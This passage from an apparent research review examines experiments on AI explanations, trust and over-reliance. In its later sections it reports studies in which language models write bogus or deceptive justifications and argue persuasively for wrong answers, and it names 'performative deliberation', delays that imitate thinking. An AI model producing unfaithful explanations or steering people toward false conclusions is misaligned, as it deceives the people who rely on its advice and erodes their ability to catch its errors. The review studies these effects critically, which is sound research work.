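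The display drew on interviews in which an AI spoke with people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on these subjects. A language model then estimated how strongly each person would support each proposal. The display placed the interviewees on a chart from low to high support, and viewers could open a profile to read excerpts and hear the person's voice. Viewers had to open three profiles, one from each part of the range, but on average they opened about four and listened to six minutes of audio.

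The researchers randomly assigned participants to have the interview, see the display, do both or do neither. Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote. The table gives the effects of the display in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of the display | 90% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the decision was reached | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 | < .001 |
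| Trust | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 | < .001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 | .06 |
| Sense that one's input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 | .06 |
| Reported learning about the topic | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 | < .001 |
| Reported change in own position | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.63 | .08 |
| Actual policy support | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 | .32 |

The effects in the table apply only to people who were not interviewed, because the statistical model includes a separate term for people who had both the interview and the display. For trust, that term is −0.53, so the display's effect among interviewed people was only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed participants may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, this resembles the frustration effect Folger described.

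The display probably improved understanding. Viewers rated other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect, and several said in interviews that they could see why someone disagreed with them. Their own policy views hardly changed, so the display did not win their trust by changing their minds about the policy. Losers' consent means accepting a result while still thinking it mistaken. Some viewers also remained critical. One objected that majority support was "not a reason", since nobody had said whether the policy would be good for business.

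However, all the measures of understanding are self-reports. Nobody tested whether viewers knew more about the policies or could describe the other side's arguments accurately. Participants also said they had changed their positions somewhat, but their answers before and after show no meaningful change. Their reports of having learned something may also be inaccurate.

More importantly, the results were simulated. The researchers wanted every participant to lose, so they selected profiles of real people to match the outcome each participant would see. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and were told it had failed, while opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it and were told it had passed.

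This was a reasonable way to study losing, and it also shows that the increase in trust cannot have depended on whether the decision reflected the group's opinion, because the display raised trust in opposite results drawn from the same pool of people. Some participants suspected that the vote percentages were not real. One of them put the doubt aside after hearing their own recording, which was good evidence that the profiles were genuine but not that the vote count was.

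Viewers may have come to better understand the people who disagreed with them, but their greater trust in the decision rested on a false picture of the vote, and MacCoun uses that kind of false belief to distinguish manipulation from reasonable acceptance. Willingness to comply rose much less than trust, so "acquiescence" is not quite the right word for the result. To separate the effect of better understanding from that of the false picture, an experiment would have to show some people a representative crowd and others a skewed one, and check whether trust falls when the crowd is skewed. It would also need a simpler display for comparison, since Fulay and colleagues could not tell whether the voices, the life stories or just the chart of opinions had made the difference.

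### The AI penalty

Other evidence suggests that AI can discourage people from taking part in deliberation. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, recruited by the polling company Ipsos. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the tasks were assigned to humans and three to AI.

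People were less willing to take part when AI performed the task, and expected a lower-quality discussion. Both differences were about 0.3 points, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for quality. The differences were small or absent among people who saw benefits in AI, worried little about its risks or tended to attribute human qualities to it. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises and organises arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

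This conflicts less with the losers' consent experiment than it may seem to. The German respondents imagined a discussion between humans that AI would help to run, and did not learn of any decision. In the other experiment, all four groups knew that AI was involved, and the researchers compared people who saw the display with people who did not. AI may therefore lower people's expectations of a process, while a display of that process raises their opinion of it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that people who experience AI facilitation may come to like it better, but argue that first impressions matter because most people must decide whether to take part before trying it. An organisation that relied on a display to win people over would not reach those who had already decided not to take part.

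### What vignettes cannot show

Participants in a vignette experiment don't bear the consequences of the decision they read about, such as being refused a loan or sent to prison. Yurrita and colleagues wrote their vignette about someone else, Kim, partly to exclude self-interest, because people who receive a bad result themselves tend to call the process unfair. Excluding self-interest makes the effects of an explanation or an appeal easier to detect, but it also removes what may be the strongest influence on a real applicant. Vignettes may therefore overstate how much explanations and appeals affect real applicants. They could also understate it, since research on human institutions finds that procedure matters most to people who received a bad result. Vignettes alone cannot show which effect is larger.

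Real applicants also know things that a reader of Kim's case cannot, such as what they earn, whether they have paid off a debt and whether a large deposit was a one-off payment. An explanation that mentions the wrong income might reassure the reader but immediately alert the applicant. Vignettes may therefore underestimate how much explanations help decision subjects find factual mistakes in their own files. They are a better guide to errors that applicants cannot see either, such as a badly chosen factor or a prediction that is unreliable for people like them.

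The larger gap is that researchers have rarely varied whether the decision is correct. Binns and colleagues wrote their own explanations instead of taking them from a working system, and set aside whether explanations reflect a model's actual logic. They recognised that a style of explanation could inflate perceived justice by exploiting cognitive biases. But someone who rates a refusal as fairer when it comes with an explanation may be responding sensibly to good reasons or accepting bad ones too readily, and the rating is the same either way.

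A better vignette would include refusals with and without a detectable mistake, such as an income figure that differs from the one on the application. Researchers could then ask participants whether Kim should appeal, and compare how much an explanation reduces appeals against sound and mistaken refusals.

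## Experiments with displays that carry no information

When an explanation makes a refusal seem fairer, the reasons it contains may be the cause. Researchers can rule this out with placebo explanations, which contain no real reasons.

### The photocopier study

The idea comes from a field experiment in a New York university library, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

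| People who let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit as long as the request includes something that sounds like a reason, but think about the reason when the favour is larger. In a companion experiment, they sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only a request to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who received it as an unsigned request, the usual form for office memos, sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in a less familiar form.

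The main result of this famous study is a difference between 14 people and 9. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points. The evidence that the empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones is even weaker (33 points, with a standard error of 19). Gelman also complains that popular accounts leave out the results for large favours and present "because" as a magic word.

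A partial replication by Folkes (1985), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, did not support the original finding. Folkes varied the reasons requesters gave at the copier. People complied less when the reason was within the requester's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it was not, such as feeling sick, which suggests that they were listening. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

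If empty reasons do stop working when compliance is a burden, the people a decision affects and the people who review it should react to them differently. A loan applicant who accepts a refusal goes without the loan, and so has a strong reason to read the explanation closely. For a reviewer, accepting the decision is easier than overriding it. An empty reason might therefore keep working on reviewers even when the decision matters a great deal to someone else.

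### Placebo explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the photocopier effect carries over to software. Thirty people with an IT background used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real explanations of what the app calculated and how certain it was.

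Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The salad was an acceptable answer, because the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would set back her diet too much. The placebo also carried a little information. Users read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but some participants mentioned the promise of a better result when they explained their choice.

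Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically, which is sensible with ten people per group. Even if explanations had no effect on what people chose, a gap as large as the one between zero people in one group and four in the other would appear about 9% of the time. The tie between the placebo and the real explanations is no more informative, because the true rates could differ by 40 percentage points in either direction.

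A study of similar size found no placebo effect. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert had 37 adolescents use Wiski, a mathematics platform that recommended exercises. A placebo group read that the platform recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". A second group saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need, with a chart of how many their peers had needed, and a third saw no explanation. Trust did not differ significantly between the placebo group and the group without explanations. Real explanations raised a combined trust score, which included the platform's perceived competence and transparency, but not answers to a direct question about trusting its recommendations.

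With about 12 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 1.2 standard deviations or more. That is larger than any effect of the display in the losers' consent experiment. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 175 people per group. The adolescents' results therefore don't rule out a substantial placebo effect, and the nutrition study's results could have occurred without one. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, since only a very large difference can reach statistical significance.

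In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 participants learned to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, all three groups saw the correct answer. One group also saw a placebo message from an AI agent, and another saw a useful message. For one case, the placebo message said claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The useful message said the person would live long and should claim late to get higher monthly payments. In a later test without help, the placebo group missed the best age by an average of 3.05 years, compared with 2.87 for the group without messages and 2.52 for the group with useful messages.

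The two groups with messages were equally satisfied with the agent, although only the useful messages improved performance, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. The researchers had also expected any explanation to be more satisfying than none, but the placebo group rated the practice session about the same as the group without messages. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, an earlier chess study by the same team (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), also compared placebo messages ("This move is the most advantageous") with useful ones, and players did better on tests after the useful ones.

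The clearest sign that empty explanations can raise agreement comes from *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), in which 225 people rated how much they agreed with an AI's labels for distorted images. The placebo explanations were circular, such as "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy". *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that they strongly increased agreement compared with no explanation. Some of the labels were wrong, so the study comes close to testing over-reliance, but a rise in average agreement does not show whether people agreed more with the wrong labels, the right ones or both.

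*Beyond Satisfaction* also describes two experiments in which placebo explanations improved people's impressions of a human source but not of a machine. In one, the explanations increased trust, and in the other, they reduced suspicions that a content moderator was biased. If this pattern holds generally, the photocopier result may have more to do with courtesy between people than with explanations themselves, and would be a poor guide to how people respond to software.

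### Bogus explanations

A placebo contains almost no information, but a language model can easily write a detailed and plausible explanation that has no connection to the decision. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call these bogus explanations, which have high plausibility but no faithfulness to what produced the answer.

Eighty people each listened to clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Forty of them also saw ChatGPT's explanation of each prediction. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

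Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. When the AI disagreed with people who had been right, they gave up their answer in 7% of cases with explanations and 9% without. The share of these cases in which they kept their answer (the RSR) was therefore about 0.93 with explanations and 0.91 without. People who had been wrong switched in 11% of cases in both groups (a RAIR of 0.11).

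None of these differences is statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that bogus explanations made people follow the AI less. By chance, the explanation group had also taken longer over its first answers and got more of them right, which may have made its members more confident. Because 63 of the 80 participants never switched, the explanations had little opportunity to change anyone's behaviour. Answering first may also have anchored people to their own guesses, which would not happen to the benefits reviewer.

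By contrast, reported trust was higher with explanations than without (medians of −0.22 and −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), although only 31 participants completed this questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody remarked that some mentioned things the AI could not have known, such as the singer's delivery, when it supposedly had only the lyrics, the artist and the country. One person noticed that explanations for different songs contradicted each other. A reviewer who reads many cases could spot such contradictions, unlike an applicant who sees only one explanation.

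People seem to agree with an AI less when its explanations are visibly wrong, which gives them some protection against bad explanations, but only those whose faults they can see. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI that was equally accurate in every group. They agreed with it most when its explanations were accurate, less when it gave none, and least when its explanations were inaccurate. They also found the inaccurate explanations less helpful than the accurate ones.

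### Displays of effort

A display can also suggest diligence without giving any reasons. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments on websites that show users the work being done for them. In the first, 266 people searched for a flight on a simulated travel site, and most waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. The search results were identical, but people who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

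In the second experiment, 118 people tried two sites that returned the same flights, one instantly and one after a wait, and said which they would choose.

| Share preferring the slower site | 30-second wait | 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Site showed its work | 62% | 63% |
| Site showed only a progress bar | 42% | 23% |

Buell and Norton call this the labour illusion. They attribute it to gratitude, because people who thought the site had made an effort felt more appreciative and valued the service more. The third experiment tested whether the effect arose simply because users learned how much the site did. Some participants saw a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with only a progress bar. They estimated that the service had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the search estimated 28. Yet those who watched the search rated the service higher, 5.13 compared with 4.49.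 In the fourth experiment, searching 36 sites instead of 3 had no significant effect on ratings.

A show of effort can make a disappointing result worse, much as a hearing can increase resentment when people then lose. In the fifth experiment, a simulated dating site gave every participant a "perfect match" with the same compatibility score, but varied how attractive the person in the photo was. When the photo was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it 2.47, compared with 3.24 among those who got their match instantly. When the photo was attractive, the ratings were 4.06 and 3.34, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

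People could see at once whether they liked the photo, but a reviewer cannot tell so easily that a benefit claim was wrongly refused. A show of effort may therefore improve the reviewer's opinion of the system, as it did for the travel customers. An applicant who badly needed the money is more likely to react like the disappointed users of the dating site.

People can mistake even a pause for effort. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Everyone used GPT-4o for writing tasks or advice. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no label indicating that the model was thinking.

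People rated the chatbot's answers as less thoughtful after a 2-second delay (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated them as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), but usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. Of the variation that other factors did not explain, the delay accounted for 3.7% in thoughtfulness ratings and 3.2% in usefulness ratings. Each significant difference was small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and ratings were high at every delay.

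Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% said they took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical fault. Tan and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the tendency to read delay as thinking through "performative deliberation", pacing that imitates mental effort. Other researchers instead use delays to give reviewers time to think.

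### Ratings and wrong answers

Delay did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the chatbot, how many prompts they sent or how often they copied its text. The tasks, such as inventing a slogan or advising a friend, had no wrong answers for participants to accept or reject. The travel sites all returned reasonable flights, so users who preferred the slower one lost time but did not make a mistake. These experiments show that a display of effort can improve people's opinion of a service, but they did not measure over-reliance. The Eurovision study did measure it and found no increase.

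*Quality Without Usefulness* comes closer to a reviewer's task. Its participants judged how large the error in a model's prediction was, and all of them saw the same kinds of data about the prediction. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one taken from a different case, differences that chance could easily explain. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. The increase for real explanations was statistically significant, while the increase for mismatched ones fell just short of significance (p = .051). A benefits reviewer who felt surer without judging any better would have less reason to ask the applicant for more documents.

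## Experiments with explanations attached to AI advice

Unlike placebo explanations, most explanations in working systems contain something about the specific case, such as a chatbot's reasons for its answer or the words that influenced a classifier. This content might help people catch mistakes, or it might only make them agree with the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

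By 2020 several experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one of them, people working alone classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy, the model reached 87%, and people who had the model's help reached 75%, which is lower than if they had copied its every answer. When the AI is that much more accurate than the participants, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy.

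Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people took part in each condition. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for an LSAT answer.

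For beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. People who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions they did worse when it was wrong. A beer review is either positive or negative, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong gave the same answer as the AI, and the lower accuracy in those cases means more over-reliance.

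Book reviews were the exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI's advice was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that people rarely made unaided. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, so they could see the AI fail on easy cases. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

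Showing people the evidence for a second possible answer seemed to make them more cautious. In an adaptive version, participants saw this evidence only when the AI's confidence was low, and they agreed with the AI less in those cases. But their accuracy did not improve, because they also had to work out which of the doubtful recommendations were wrong.

Few people used the explanations to check the AI. Of roughly 330 comments from people who had seen explanations, 17 mentioned checking the AI's reasoning, while 29 described using the highlights to read faster. Some people may have checked without mentioning it. Participants preferred better explanations, even though these did not help them more. For beer reviews, 53% found an adaptive explanation useful when an expert had written it, compared with 38% when the AI had produced it, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

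### What average accuracy leaves out

Later studies have also mostly found that explanations add little accuracy. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite a 2022 meta-study by Schemmer and others that found no significant benefit in most experiments. They name detecting deceptive text as an exception, but the AI in the hotel review experiment was far better than people at that kind of task.

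An average like this combines right advice with wrong advice and good advisers with poor ones. When every decision is a yes or a no, the change in accuracy is

change in accuracy = q × (change in H) − (1 − q) × (change in F)

where q is the share of advice that is right, and H and F are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The transcript in the benefits office raised H by 5 percentage points and F by 20. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the two changes cancel out. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy by almost 4 points, and if it were right half the time, accuracy would fall by 7.5 points. Studies could therefore report a benefit, no effect or harm even if explanations changed people's behaviour in exactly the same way each time.

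Confidence can also rise without accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and did not change after they saw the explanation (p = .960), but their confidence increased over the course of the experiment. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many people evidently rejected advice they should have taken. The explanation may have had less influence because participants saw it only after responding to the AI's answer.

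### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations have failed to reduce over-reliance because researchers tested them in settings where the explanations saved people little effort. In their account, a person who receives advice can either accept it or engage with the task, by solving it alone or by checking the advice. Accepting takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. People weigh the effort of engaging against the benefit of a correct answer, often unconsciously, and choose the option that seems more worthwhile.

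Put simply, and assuming that a check always finds and corrects a mistake, checking is worthwhile when

p × V > k

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, V is the value of getting the answer right and k is the cost of checking. If advice is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns one cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent.

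An explanation encourages people to check an AI's advice if it makes checking easier. It can't make checking easier when the task is already easy, or when reading the explanation takes as much effort as the task itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a reading comprehension question whose explanation takes about as long to read as the passage. They predict that explanations will reduce over-reliance more when tasks are harder, and that over-reliance will fall as explanations become easier to check and correct answers become more valuable.

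They tested these predictions with mazes that had four possible exits. Participants saw the exit suggested by an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw its proposed route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The estimates below are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentages, and positive numbers mean less over-reliance.

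| Comparison | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
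| Highlighted route instead of written directions, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Highlighted routes clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes, where they also improved accuracy. Written directions for the same route worked no better than having no explanation, because participants had to trace each step themselves. In another experiment, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

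With an even clearer display, in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. But this display requires detecting where the AI went wrong, and a system that could do that would do better to correct the answer. The highlighted route is therefore a fairer test of what an explanation can do.

Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A list of the factors behind a benefit refusal proves much less, since every factor may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by giving no information about the AI's accuracy. Outside the laboratory, a polished explanation may lower people's estimate of p by making a mistake seem less likely, which would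 give them less reason to check even if the explanation made checking easier.

V has a further problem in the case of the benefits reviewer, because the applicant gains most from a corrected refusal while the reviewer does the work of finding the error. Unless the office rewards catching mistakes, reviewers may reasonably conclude that checking is not worth their time.

A visible mistake in an explanation does not always lead people to question the advice. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a clerical job in insurance and finance. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score for the applicant. Three scores were accurate, judged by the ratings of six graduate students in a pilot study, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a chart of how five factors, such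 as work experience and English skills, had influenced the score. The charts for the inaccurate scores contained clear mistakes. One showed an applicant's English skills and final grade lowering the score, although the CV showed fluent English and an above-average grade.

People's own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15, so they did notice that something was wrong. But people who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not (p = .003), although the researchers had expected the charts to make the mistakes more obvious. The charts made little difference for accurate scores. This comparison was exploratory, and all the errors were large and in the same direction. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), but reported trust was about the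 same.

The effort of checking may explain why the charts failed and the highlighted routes succeeded. To find a mistake in a chart, participants had to compare each factor with the CV, which took about as much effort as judging the CV themselves. Mistakes in the charts were also less clear-cut than a route that runs through a wall. People can disagree about how much fluent English should help a clerk, so a low bar on the chart may look like an opinion they do not share.

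### Fairness as a reason to override

Some explanations are easy to read but tell people about the wrong thing. In an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and its mistakes tended to follow gender stereotypes, with female professors mistaken for teachers and male teachers for professors. One group saw highlights from a model that relied on gendered words, another saw highlights from a model that relied on words relevant to the job, and a third saw no explanations. The two models made identical recommendations, so only the apparent reasons differed.

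Neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but the explanations changed which recommendations they overrode. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted thought the AI was less fair and more often went against the stereotype, for example by classifying more women as professors. Those who saw job-related words highlighted tended to accept recommendations that fitted the stereotype, including wrong ones. Gallaga's University of Texas article *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that highlighting gendered words rather than relevant ones made overrides 4.5 percentage points more likely, and that the additional overrides were no more accurate.

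Suppose the AI classifies two women as teachers, but one is a professor. If the highlights show gendered words in both biographies, a participant who suspects bias has the same reason to override both recommendations. Overriding both corrects one mistake and creates another. Across many cases, this can make the error rates for men and women more equal without making the decisions more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues found that highlighting gendered words narrowed the gap in error rates, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

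More equal error rates may be worth having, particularly if the AI's mistakes consistently harm one group. But participants achieved them by changing who suffered from mistakes, so anyone who measured only fairness between groups could wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped people detect errors. The experiment also shows that a developer could easily reduce overrides without improving the system, by replacing a model that uses suspicious-looking words with one that produces the same results from respectable-looking words.

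Reviewers who judge a system by its stated reasons are much like people who judge a court by its procedure. They would rightly be alarmed if a benefits system mentioned an applicant's nationality when refusing a claim, though the refusal might still be correct. A refusal that mentioned only income and savings would seem proper even if the system had added up the income wrongly.

### Explanations for wrong answers

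In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) compare mazes with chess. A maze is hard to solve, but a proposed route is easy to check. In chess, an inexperienced player struggles both to find the best move and to judge a suggested one. The researchers argue that people depend most on an explanation when they cannot assess the answer, which is also when a misleading explanation is most dangerous.

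In one experiment, 162 participants each classified eight items that were hard to assess. They gave a first answer, saw a prediction from a system called SAL3, and then decided whether to change their answer. SAL3 chose its predictions at random and was wrong half the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw explanations written to justify them, whether they were right or wrong. People who saw explanations changed their answers to match the system significantly more often, were more confident in their final answers, and reported more trust. Because the predictions were random, the system's ability gave them no reason to rely on it more.

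The Eurovision experiment with bogus explanations found no such increase, but it had half as many participants and could easily have missed one.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how adding an AI-written explanation changes the effect of a false verdict. The 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and then revised their ratings. The feedback called each headline true or false, and was sometimes wrong. For some participants, it also included a reason. The researchers produced these reasons by asking GPT-3, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because", and selected the best ones for the experiment.

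Wrong verdicts without reasons increased belief in false headlines (coefficient 0.71) and reduced belief in true ones (−1.72). Adding a deceptive explanation shifted beliefs further in the wrong direction, by 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. One possible reason is that people who already lean towards the right answer can move only a little further towards it when an honest explanation confirms it, but can move much further away when a deceptive one contradicts it. The deceptive explanations were therefore not necessarily better arguments. Danry and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that false claims are more novel and emotional.

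People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Because they rated their own knowledge, this result may reflect overconfidence rather than expertise, but reviewers still have little reason to rely on feeling well informed.

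Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared a bare statement of the answer with a conversation, in which an assistant can add reasons and answer objections. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then received advice on five of them. Some chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them, while others saw only a message stating which answer was correct. On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student was very confident in (95% on average). The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

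| Earlier advice | Conversation | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and students learned the correct answers | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, and students learned the correct answers | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, but students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, but students did not learn the correct answers | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students adopted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% of those who saw only the answer. Students who learned the correct answers along the way became much more wary of an assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, a record of four wrong answers made no significant difference. Like the students without feedback, benefits reviewers usually aren't told soon afterward which refusals were mistaken.

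The results on the earlier questions are more favourable to explanations. Among students who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, 81% accepted its answer after a conversation when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, compared with 25% and 32% after a bare answer. Conversation therefore raised RAIR from 0.25 to 0.81 and lowered RSR from 0.68 to 0.52. Students accepted wrong advice more often, but they also became better at distinguishing it from right advice, as the gap between the two acceptance rates rose from −7 percentage points to 33. If right and wrong advice had been equally common in these disagreements, about 67% of students would have ended up with the correct answer after a conversation and 47% after a bare answer.

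This comparison was exploratory, and different students received the right and the wrong advice. The benefit also seems to depend on what people already know, because someone who is guessing about physics has nothing to compare a bad argument with. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student felt very unsure about, and the assistant was about as persuasive when it was wrong (82%) as when it was right (76%).

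A more skilful adviser may weaken this protection. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The gap was 32 points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, although this difference could be due to chance (p = .27). The assistants in all four experiments were instructed to persuade people of an assigned answer, so these figures measure how persuasive an adviser can be when trying to persuade, not how often ordinary chatbots mislead their users.

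### When mistakes become visible

Explanations give people a chance to catch an error if it is visible in the text and the reader can recognise it. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones, but that contradictions within an explanation reduced over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants said they treated logical fallacies in explanations as a sign that a verdict might be unreliable.

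Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the verdict would have to be right whenever the explanation was true. Invalid deceptive explanations produced less belief in false headlines than valid ones did (−0.35, p = .02). The estimate for true headlines was almost as large but not statistically significant (−0.31, p = .13). Danry and colleagues conclude that validity matters mainly for false headlines, but two such similar estimates are weak evidence of a difference.

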